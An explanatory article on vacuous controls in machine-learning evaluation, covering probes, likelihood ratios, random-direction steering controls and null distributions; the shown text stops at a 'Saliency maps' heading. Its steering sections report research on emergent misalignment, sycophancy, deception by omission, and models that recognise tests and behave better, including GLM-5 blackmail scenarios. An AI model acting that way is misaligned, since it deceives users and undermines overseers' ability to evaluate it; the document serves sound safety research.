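# Controls that cannot fail and other vacuous checks in machine-learning evaluation

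## What a control is for, and when passing one shows nothing

A control is a comparison that researchers run to rule out another explanation of a result. Machine-learning researchers use controls in capability evaluation (measuring what a model can do), red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (studying how a model computes its answers). A control is informative only if it is *discriminating*, meaning that its result is likely to differ depending on whether the claim in question is true. Some published controls are instead *vacuous checks*, whose results would be the same, or nearly so, whether or not the claim is true. Vacuous checks do little harm when researchers label them as such, but they become a problem when a table lists them beside discriminating controls and readers count them as passes.

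### A score of exactly 0.500

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) give an unusually frank example in *Have I Seen Enough?*. They ask whether models that answer questions about video carry an internal signal for "readiness", meaning that the footage so far contains the evidence for the answer. A network's *activations* are the vector of numbers it computes internally for a given input, and a *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from that vector. They left the video models unchanged and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ready example outranks a randomly chosen not-ready one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across seven models, the probes scored 0.733 to 0.905.

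They also ran the probe at layer 0, on the raw input embeddings, before the first layer of the network has done any work. The last token of the prompt is the same token on every row, and at layer 0 nothing from the video has reached it yet. The probe therefore receives one identical vector every time and gives every row the same score. Every comparison between a ready and a not-ready row is a tie, a tie counts as half, and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. (Plain accuracy would not have to land there. In one of the datasets 3,600 of 5,695 rows were ready, so a predictor stuck on "ready" would be right 63% of the time.)

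A chart by Ben-Ami and colleagues starts at 0.500 and climbs to 0.8 or 0.9 in the middle layers. The starting value serves as a control, but any network with this architecture would produce it, including an untrained one. In an appendix, they write that this control only verifies the wiring, and that it "cannot fail and should never be offered as evidence on its own". Yet in the main text they cite the same 0.500 when arguing that readiness appears only after vision and language interact. That conclusion may well be right, but the 0.500 is not evidence for it.

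The useful layer-0 comparison instead averages activations over the image tokens. These activations contain raw visual features, so a probe on them can succeed if ready and not-ready clips simply look different. The probe scored 0.579 to 0.683 on the same rows. Matching the main result would have undermined that result, but the probe scored lower in all seven models.

### Negative, positive and matched controls

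A *negative control* is a run in which the effect should be absent, used to see whether the method reports it anyway. A *positive control* is a run in which researchers know the effect is present, used to see whether the method can detect it. *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2021) makes these definitions exact by writing Y(w) for the outcome a person would have under treatment w. In its running example, the treatment is coffee and the outcome is the change in blood pressure. Sitting quietly is a negative control because Y(w) = 0, and a drug known to raise that patient's blood pressure is a positive control because Y(w) ≠ 0. If the cuff shows a rise in people who sat quietly, or no change in people who took the drug, the measurement is at fault, regardless of coffee's effect.

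These two runs don't show which ingredient of coffee is responsible. Identifying it depends on the comparison drink. Hunter and colleagues point out that comparing coffee with no drink at all measures the effect of everything in the cup. Comparing it with water measures the effect of everything except the fluid, and comparing it with decaffeinated coffee measures the effect of the caffeine. Decaffeinated coffee is a *matched control*, which means it shares every property of the real treatment except the one the claim is about.

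In probing, the usual negative control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Ben-Ami and colleagues did this on every dataset. Most of the shuffled scores were close to 0.5, but one was 0.578, because readiness was more common in some video sources than in others and the probe could tell the sources apart. They therefore compared their score of 0.827 on that dataset with 0.578, since comparing it with an assumed baseline of 0.5 would have overstated the result.

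Positive controls matter most when a test finds no effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example using *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), models that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can test whether a feature matters by *ablation*, which means removing a component or direction from the activations and seeing what changes. The paper's positive controls were directions taken from the model's gradients, whose removal ought to have a predictable effect. In two set-ups using the language model Pythia-410M, removing them often produced the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test. In two set-ups using the smaller Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the directions. A finding of "no effect" is therefore some evidence that a feature doesn't matter in Pythia-160M, but very little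 evidence in Pythia-410M.

It is hard to match a control to an intervention in every respect that matters. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. This cue made models choose that answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer draws on the cue. In the strongest case, he found a direction in the activations that recovered the cue almost perfectly, and intervening along it shifted the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry in all three repetitions. But when he fitted another direction with the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels, it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The random direction had controlled for the geometry of the intervention but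 not for the contribution of the fitting procedure.

The same caution applies to a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour.

### The likelihood ratio

How much a passed check should move anyone's belief depends on two probabilities. Their quotient is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, if the claim is true) / P(pass, if the claim is false)

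By Bayes's theorem, the odds on a claim after a control passes are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probability of passing if the claim is true to the probability of passing if it is false. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. If a control passes with probability 0.99 whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50%. If it passes with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the belief rises to 90%.

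| Passes if claim is true | Passes if claim is false | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% | 9% |

The check in the row with 1.00 and 0.98 can be informative, because a failure would refute the claim. But if researchers report only a pass, they have raised the claim's probability by just half a percentage point.

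Averaged over the possible results of a test, belief after the test must equal belief before it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, writes this as P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|~E)P(~E), where H is the claim and E is a pass. If a pass is certain, P(E) is 1, so P(H|E) equals P(H) and passing cannot change the belief. If a pass is 99% likely overall, it can raise a belief of 50% to at most 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%. Yudkowsky's example is a priest's 1631 account of witch trials in which both fear and calm were taken as proof of guilt. In Garrabrant's (2019) example, from *Yes Requires the Possibility of No*, Bob asks for a favour in a way that makes Charlie afraid to refuse, so Bob can't learn from a yes whether Charlie was willing.

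The rows with ratios of 1.06 and 90 come from *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), which discusses systems that reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan. The figures are illustrative. Suppose the test is whether the reconstructed picture looks realistic. An image generator makes realistic pictures with or without the brain data, so a system that works passes with probability 0.95 and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.90. Now suppose the same reconstruction must instead pick out the true image from 100 candidates. A spurious reconstruction passes with probability of about 0.01. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the numerator, the pass rate when the claim is true, is usually near 1, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the denominator, the pass rate when the claim is false. A negative control is a way to measure that second rate.

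One difficulty is that "the claim is false" covers many situations. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects to ratios for this reason. One white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" when the only rival is "all swans are black", but it barely tests the 90% figure. Under her own standard, severity, a result supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have found the claim false if it were. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this standard to machine learning, with a test that an algorithm will probably fail if it doesn't predict what it is supposed to.

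Mayo has also long disagreed with Bayesians about whether the way researchers selected a result should change its weight as evidence. This disagreement hardly matters for vacuous checks. If a false claim would pass nearly as often as a true one, the likelihood ratio is near 1, and if false claims nearly always pass, the test is not severe. Her swan example does matter, because each control rules out only particular rival explanations. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could fit anything, but not whether it reads something correlated with the label.

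### Low power, confounding and contamination

Three more familiar faults can look like vacuity from the outside.

A test has low statistical power when it has too little data for the size of the effect. Suppose a team runs a negative control to look for a bias, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real bias only 20% of the time. A clean result then has probability 0.95 if there is no bias and 0.80 if there is one, so it raises a 50% belief in "no bias" to 54%. With enough data to detect the bias 90% of the time, the same clean result raises that belief to 90%. More data would not help the layer-0 probe, which would score 0.500 even on a million rows. If a low-powered test detects a real bias only as often as it raises a false alarm, a clean result is equally likely with or without the bias. The ratio of those probabilities is exactly 1, and the test is vacuous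 in practice until someone collects more data.

Epidemiologists run into this often, because they use negative controls to look for hidden bias in observational studies. In a hypothetical example from Hunter and colleagues, a study of weight and mortality could use deaths in car accidents as a control, since weight should not affect them. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions in the most common framework. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the biases that threaten the main result. A control that meets only the first condition can pass however biased the study is. The paper cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) notes that even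 a well-chosen control can mislead, because two biases in opposite directions can cancel and leave a null result.

Confounding means that some other variable produces the result. A confounded test can still fail, so it is not vacuous in that sense, but it responds to the wrong thing. In the readiness study, confounding left one test close to vacuous. When Ben-Ami and colleagues took their not-ready clips only from before the evidence appeared, late clips were always ready and early ones never were. A predictor given only the time reached an AUROC of 0.940 on one version of the data, so a high probe score on that sample could not distinguish a model that tracks evidence from one that tracks time. Taking not-ready clips from both before and after the evidence made the test informative again. The time-only predictor fell to 0.515, while the probe fell only from 0.911 to 0.877.

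Data contamination means that test material has leaked into training, so a model can pass from memory. Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula shows how this weakens a good test. For a single analysis, a system without the ability has an overall pass rate of (1 − λ)g + λr, where g is its chance of passing an uncontaminated test, r is its chance of passing through the leak, and λ is the degree of leakage from 0 to 1. For the test with 100 candidates, g = 0.01. If r = 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 90 with no leakage, about 9 with λ at 0.1, and about 2 with λ at 0.5. With complete leakage the ratio is 1, which makes the test of ability vacuous.

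### What a check that must pass is good for

Checks with a known answer are still worth running, because if the arithmetic forces a value, any other value means something in the set-up differs from what the researchers assumed.

In one of Ben-Ami and colleagues' datasets, each clip appears once with a question about an object in it (ready) and once with a question about an object that never appears (not ready). A probe given only the raw pixels gets the same input under both labels, so it should score 0.500. It scored 0.069, which is as far from chance as 0.931. This happened because they had held out whole objects in cross-validation, to test the main probe on objects it had not been trained on, and this put the two copies of a clip into different folds. The pixel probe could then be trained on a clip with one label and tested on it with the opposite label. When both copies were in the same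 fold, it scored 0.500. Smaller departures from the expected score can be informative too. A different layer-0 check, at the tokens for the answer letters, scored 0.507 and 0.485 on two datasets where it should have scored exactly 0.500, and both datasets turned out to mix two-option and four-option questions.

Whether a check is vacuous depends on the claim it is meant to support. The forced 0.500 has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that a model represents readiness, so it is no evidence for that claim. But it is fairly good evidence that the rows, folds and layers are in order, because a correct pipeline always produces it and many broken ones don't.

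A paper can list a result as a control even when the design guarantees it. *Wide Learning* (2026) lists eight controls against alternative explanations of a learner's success at discovering a hidden binary variable. In one, the learner's queries return the same symbol whatever the variable's value, so its error is exactly 0.5. In another, a learner that may only reuse old addresses has a success rate of exactly zero, because none of the old addresses can be right for a new case. The paper openly derives both values from the design, and they help describe it, but neither result could have counted against the claim. The eighth control could have failed, but ordinary adaptation cut the error on a separate task from 0.5 to 0.

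### Six routes to a vacuous check

Sometimes a check is vacuous because it examined nothing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a program Hill wrote to confirm that reported results match the files behind them. An outside engineer submitted a report of 9,999 verdicts when the evidence held only 3, and replaced the contents of the evidence file with "null". The program recomputed the results from the empty file, found no mismatch and printed a pass. Hill calls this a vacuous pass. Hardware engineers use the related term "vacuity" and have long had tools for detecting properties that hold only trivially. Hill notes that "nothing bad was found" means little until someone has shown that the check can detect a problem.

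The same thing happens without an adversary. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines hand-written rules that restrict who may do what in a computer system. It checks that no rule blocks a request the system should grant. Twelve of 113 rules passed because they covered no requests. One of them restricted only registered private receivers, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. The remedy was to also check that each rule covers at least one request, which added no overhead.

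In machine-learning evaluation, checks become vacuous by at least six routes:

- The comparison is inert. The control condition barely touches the model, so almost any real intervention will beat it.
- A *null model* earns the score too. This is a stand-in that lacks the property under study, such as an untrained network.
- Algebra fixes the result, as it does for the layer-0 probe.
- The answer is available elsewhere. A *blind baseline*, a predictor with no access to the thing supposedly being measured, scores about as well.
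- The scoring gives credit for doing nothing, so that a *null agent*, which takes no action or returns an empty answer, collects points.
- The test cannot detect harm, and a dangerous model comes out as clean as a safe one.

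## Comparing an intervention with a random direction

When researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to govern some behaviour, they test it by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the behaviour changes. The usual control is to repeat the test with a random direction. If only the first run changes the behaviour, they report that the effect is specific to the direction they found. The random run could have undermined that claim in some experiments, but in others it had almost no chance of changing the behaviour, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses.

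### The standard experiment

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, study abstention, which means declining to answer. They built pairs of questions that share a template and differ only in something that should make a model abstain. One pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. Their experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, goes like this:

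1. Run 64 pairs through the model and record the activations at the last token of each question.
2. Average the activations over the questions that call for abstention, subtract the average over the answerable ones, and rescale the difference to length 1. This is the "abstention direction".
3. Add 16 times this direction to the activations at one layer (or subtract it) while the model answers new questions. A second model judges whether each reply is an abstention.
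4. Do the same with a random direction of length 1.

At some middle layers, adding the abstention direction made the model abstain more and subtracting it made the model abstain less, while the random direction had no clear systematic effect. Itai and colleagues attribute their results to "the specific orientation of the abstention direction" rather than the size of the push. They also report that the random and abstention directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. They count this in the control's favour, but it also limits what the control can show.

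### Random directions in high dimensions

The figure of 0.02 follows from the number of dimensions alone. Take any fixed direction u and a random direction g, both of length 1, in d dimensions. Since g is equally likely to point anywhere, rotating the axes so that u becomes the first axis makes no difference, and the cosine is then just the first coordinate of g. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and each has the same average. So

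average of cos²(g, u) = 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d.

Activations in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions, and 1/√2560 is 0.0198. Those in Qwen3-14B have 5,120, and 1/√5120 is 0.0140. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the cosines between 320 random directions and a real steering vector in Qwen3-14B and found a standard deviation of 0.0141.

The argument extends to a random subspace of rank k, which is spanned by k perpendicular directions. On average, it contains k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. It therefore contains k/d of the variance of isotropic activations, which are spread evenly over all directions.

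A learned direction doesn't have to be very good to beat a random one. Suppose a behaviour depends on a single direction, and a small push changes the behaviour in proportion to the push's cosine with that direction. In 2,560 dimensions, a learned direction with a cosine of only 0.1 is about five standard deviations above the mean for random directions. It would beat nearly all of them, even though only 1% of its squared length lies along the direction that matters. Beating a random direction therefore shows that the learned direction is somehow related to the behaviour, but not that it represents the behaviour.

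### Removing a random direction

A random control changes the activations by the same amount as the tested direction when the directions are added, but not necessarily when they are ablated. Adding a direction g changes the activations x to x + mg, where the researcher chooses m, so the change has the same size whichever direction g is. Ablating g changes x to x − (x·g)g, so the size of the change depends on how much of x already lay along g. For a random g in 2,560 dimensions, the part removed is typically about 2% as long as x, or 0.04% of its squared length.

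Researchers find a learned direction by looking for large, consistent differences in the activations, so it is usually one that the model uses heavily. Removing it therefore takes out much more of the activations than removing a random direction does. If the behaviour then changes, there are at least two possible explanations. The direction may carry that behaviour in particular, or removing any direction used so heavily may disrupt the model. Removing a random direction would change almost nothing under either explanation, so this control provides little evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

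Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on identical replies twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the same speaker as careful, and extracted a "persona" subspace that captures the main differences in the activations. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace on every forward pass. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% with the subspace removed.

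When a random subspace of the same rank was removed instead, the share was 27.5%. This was a relative reduction in misalignment of 0.7%, with an interval from a 7.0% increase to a 7.6% reduction. The geometry predicts about this small an effect, because a random subspace of rank 4, the rank Nadaf extracted for each subject area, holds only 4/5120, or 0.08%, of isotropic variance. Nadaf acknowledges that the control matches the rank, layers and operation but not the share of the activations that the removed subspace carries, and that no control matched that share. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace, so the interval covers variation between prompts but not between subspaces.

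The study has better evidence for its claim than this. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, so removing it might simply have damaged the assistant. Nadaf took the overlapping part out of the subspace and repeated the experiment. Misalignment could easily have returned, but it stayed at 0.0%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length produced none. However, the intervention also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained on, so it may have removed the ability to play a bad character at all. Nadaf did not run the measurement that would distinguish this explanation from the study's claim.

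One of Nadaf's random controls did have an effect. The experiment prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights within a chosen subspace, then measured how strongly the model preferred misaligned replies to aligned ones. Protecting the persona subspace lowered this preference by 0.541, but protecting a random subspace also lowered it, by 0.149, with an interval that excluded zero. Nadaf therefore attributes part of the persona result to the general effect of constraining the weights.

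*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar comparison, measuring the fraction of a steering effect that survives an ablation. Removing twelve chosen directions left a median of −0.11 of the effect, and removing twelve random ones left 0.99. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, twelve random directions account for about 0.3% of a steering vector's squared length, so the random ablation was almost certain to give a figure near 1.

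### Adding a random direction

Adding a random vector of the same length is a more serious test, because it checks whether any push of that size would have changed the behaviour. Models do respond to arbitrary pushes. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a model deceived by omission at a rate of 49.7% without steering. Six random directions moved that rate to between 40.2% and 63.8% at the strongest setting, and to between 47.4% and 55.1% at a third of that strength. A steering vector that lowered the rate to 42% at the strongest setting would look like a success compared with the unsteered model, even though that result is within the range the random directions produced.

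*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random direction lowered its outcome measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The learned direction still differed from the random one by 18 to 34 points, so the claim held up against a control that could have undermined it. The paper also calls a single random direction a limited control, which seems right given how much the results varied across six draws in the deception study.

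Sometimes a comparison with random directions undermines the original claim. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an experiment, first run without a random control, in which pushing Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. A later test compared the harm direction with 20 random directions of the same length on 100 items. The harm direction flipped no replies, while the random directions, at the 95th percentile, flipped 61% at one strength and 83% at twice that strength, so the specificity control failed. Most items had started close to the boundary between complying and refusing, and the random pushes erased the small margin that kept them on one side. The harm direction moved every item toward the safe side, so it did have a directional effect, but the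 flip rate was the wrong way to detect it.

Even when the random run could have failed, passing it rules out only the size of the push as the explanation for the effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". A vector that pushes the model from "taboo" toward "expected" also pushes it from A toward C. To separate the two effects, they kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters to different answers. They also subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

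With the original letters, the adjusted effect was 4.63 on the paper's scale, whether measured by letter or by meaning. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant "expected", B meant "taboo" and C meant "normal", the effect was 3.00 for the original letters and −0.33 for the original meanings, so the vector was mostly steering toward a letter. Comparing it with random vectors would not have revealed this, however many were used, because a random vector favours neither the letter nor the meaning. On a different dataset of moral judgements, though, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

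### Random directions that resemble the real one

A harder control makes the random directions more like the learned one. The results from many such random runs form a *null distribution*, or null. Luo and colleagues compared three nulls for *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which builds a steering vector by averaging the activation differences between paired examples, much as Itai and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues used 128 pairs to build a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong.

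They first changed what it means for two pushes to be equally strong. Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, because its outputs are more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo and colleagues instead measured how far each vector shifts the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They scaled every vector until this off-target KL was about 0.1. For small pushes the effect on a behaviour score s is then approximately

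Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv),

where κ is the off-target KL, ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and F describes how sensitive the outputs are in each direction. With κ fixed, what remains is how well the vector v lines up with the behaviour.

The *isotropic* null uses ordinary random directions. The *PCA* null uses random directions inside the eight-dimensional subspace where the activations vary most. The *sign-randomised* null flips a coin for each of the same 128 pairs to decide which member counts as positive, then rebuilds the steering vector. The real vector had an effect of 4.23.

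| Null | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real vector clearly beat the isotropic null, although the isotropic directions still had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's. Luo and colleagues also plotted effect against cosine with the real vector for all 960 random vectors. Those with a cosine of around 0.3 produced 73% of the real vector's effect, and those around 0.5 produced 85%, so a great many directions would have beaten the isotropic null. Direction matters, since reversing the vector reversed the effect, but beating isotropic directions does little to single out this vector.

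Luo and colleagues had set a corrected p-value threshold of 0.01 in advance, and the real vector missed it against the sign-randomised null, with a p-value of 0.016. This is weak evidence against the vector, because the four draws that beat it were nearly copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

The reason is that flipping signs doesn't remove a direction that most pairs share. If the pair differences all lie near one line, then adding them with random signs gives a short vector near the same line, pointing one way or the other, and rescaling makes it as strong as the original. Write dᵢ for the difference in pair i and u for the direction of their average. The randomised vector's component along u has a standard deviation equal to the root mean square of dᵢ·u, divided by √n. Its total length is about the root mean square of |dᵢ|, also divided by √n. The √n cancels, and the spread of the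 cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|).

For this vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Collecting more pairs does not shrink it. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the simulated spread ran from 0.44 to 0.92. A sign-randomised null can therefore reject a good vector, so a failure is hard to interpret, although a pass is strong evidence. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines next to the result, which takes no further runs of the model. In their positive controls, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed all the tests against a closely related set of nulls in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which shows that the tests can be passed.

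The most damaging result in the study came from a comparison that used no random directions. It presented each question twice, once with a user who had the answer wrong and once with a user who had it right. In two models, each scored in two ways, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of these four cases, steering also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector seems to have made the model more likely to disagree with the user rather than more truthful.

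Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied three controls to CAA on a larger scale, with four models, seven behaviours and 109 steering settings. CAA raised the probability of choosing the answer that shows the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124. The average gain was close to zero in every model for random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels and random vectors matched on off-target KL.

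The contrast between 0.124 and zero is less informative than it looks, because for small pushes the average over many random draws should be near zero whether or not the real vector is special. A random vector and its exact opposite are equally likely draws, as are a shuffled vector and its opposite, and their effects cancel. The effects of stronger pushes may not cancel, and the isotropic directions in Luo and colleagues' study had an average of 1.12. The range of effects from individual random vectors is a more useful comparison, and Raj reports this too. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null at 105 of the 109 settings for vectors matched on length, 92 for vectors matched on KL, and 79 for shuffled labels. On Llama 3.1 it exceeded the shuffled-label null at only 53.1% of settings. Each null had just 20 draws, so the 97.5th percentile depends on the one or two most extreme, and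 Raj treats these rates as descriptive. Leftover alignment of the kind Luo and colleagues measured may explain why shuffled labels were the hardest to beat.

Another natural null for claims about features in a sparse autoencoder is other features from the same dictionary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, looked for features that store personal information. They fine-tuned three language models on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then suppressed the feature that seemed most responsible for each type of information at each of three layers. Of the 36 cases, 17 looked successful by the usual standard, which is a drop in the probability that the model assigns to the true details. Only one still passed when they also required the details to fall in the model's ranking of candidate tokens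 and the effect to be at least five times that of a random direction of the same size.

For names at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen feature comfortably beat isotropic directions. Lee and colleagues then tried 20 random directions from the same dictionary, and 14 of them suppressed names more than the chosen feature did. For names at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, all 20 did. In the one case that passed, names at layer 16 of Llama, none of the 20 had a comparable effect, which shows that a feature can beat random directions from its dictionary. The layer 8 result shows that a feature can beat isotropic directions without being unusual for its dictionary.

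Another control is a vector built for an opposing meaning. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares vectors built for opposed ethical frameworks. If each vector instilled its own framework, the two should push the scores apart. On two additional sets of situations, both vectors in OLMo and Qwen either moved both scores the same way or left them unchanged. The same happened in Llama on one set, and on the other every average change was close to zero. Each vector might well have beaten a random direction, so that control alone might not have revealed the problem.

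### Unrelated steering vectors on GLM-5

The strongest evidence against dismissing all such controls comes from safety testing. Models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic has tried to correct for this by steering its models away from representing a situation as a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes what appears to be one of the company's system cards, which reports that random controls "had substantially smaller effects" than the most effective vector.

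The Model Transparency Team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, repeated the approach in 2026 on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model has an opportunity to commit blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, the team built the control vectors the same way as the real ones, but from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation. One pair contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf.

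According to this summary, the bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering toward "top shelf" led to no blackmail and many statements by the model that it was being tested. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably revealing real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them.

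An unrelated contrast is a different control from an isotropic direction because the difference between two real sentences probably lies in parts of the activation space that the model uses. PCA directions lie there by design, and in Luo and colleagues' study they had much larger effects than isotropic ones. The team also steered at all layers at once, which gives any vector more chances to disturb something. The bookshelf result therefore shows that a control built like the real vector can fail, but not that isotropic controls are informative. When such a control fails, a change in blackmail is no longer enough to determine whether the model's awareness of the test was the cause.

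### Nulls that no real effect can beat

The opposite fault is a null so high that even a true effect falls below it. Reblitz-Richardson ran into this when testing whether the refusal direction lies inside a "moral" subspace of rank 3. The test measured the length of a direction's projection onto the subspace, from 0 (entirely outside) to 1 (entirely inside). To count as inside, a direction had to have a longer projection than 95% of random directions drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations. These random directions favoured the dimensions the model uses most, which is a sensible improvement on isotropic directions.

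In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, that threshold was 0.557 at the last token before the model's reply. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and projected them onto the moral subspace. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, which made them look less moral than random directions.

The k/d formula explains why, because the activations at this token vary along very few directions. The *participation ratio* measures the effective number of directions. It is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. It equals the number of dimensions when all are used evenly and approaches 1 when a single one dominates. At this token it was 14.7. A random direction in 14.7 effective dimensions has a typical projection of √(3/14.7), or 0.45, onto a subspace of rank 3. In 4,096 evenly used dimensions, the typical projection would be √(3/4096),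 or 0.03. An isotropic null would therefore have been trivially easy to beat, while the covariance-matched null was impossible to beat.

Known moral directions, the positive control, also score below the null, so a low score for refusal is about as likely if refusal draws on moral concepts as if it does not (a likelihood ratio near 1). Without the positive control, the low score would have looked like a finding that refusal does not draw on moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson's rule is that when the positive control falls below the null at a position, the measurement is invalid there and cannot show that anything is absent.

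Nulls can also saturate because some models have a few dimensions with enormous values, known as massive activations. A single dimension in each model carried 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions drawn with the same covariance nearly all line up with that dimension, and so with each other. The 95th percentile of the cosine between them was 0.995 on Qwen and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.26 on OLMo-3. The threshold for projection onto the moral subspace was 0.92 on Qwen, which leaves hardly any room above it. It was 0.36 on Llama, so the saturation there appears mainly in the cosines.

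The main repair is to rescale every dimension to the same variance before computing anything. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. For OLMo-3, which had no dominant dimension in that test, the conclusion was the same before and after rescaling, which is some evidence that rescaling doesn't create results. Rescaling did not fix the problem at the narrow position in OLMo-3, where the null fell only to 0.52.

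Different repairs can also give conflicting results. In one test of refusal, rescaling put the refusal direction at 0.20 and the controls at 0.10, so refusal appeared to lie partly inside the moral subspace. Deleting the dominant dimensions instead put refusal at 0.21 and the controls at 0.45 to 0.55, which gives the opposite answer. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises researchers to stop adjusting the null and take the measurement at another token or with another prompt format. The evidence for all this comes from one research programme, which established each fault on only one or two models, but checking a known positive against the null takes very little work.

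## Interpretability scores that untrained networks also earn

A *randomisation test* is a more drastic control than a random direction, because it replaces the whole trained network instead of one vector inside it. Researchers run an explanation method on a trained network and on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then check whether the score is lower for the random network. The random network serves as a null model because it has learned nothing that the method could find. If both networks score about the same, the score is no evidence that the method found something the trained network learned. Several standard interpretability scores have this problem, though how badly depends on which weights the researchers randomise.

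### Saliency maps

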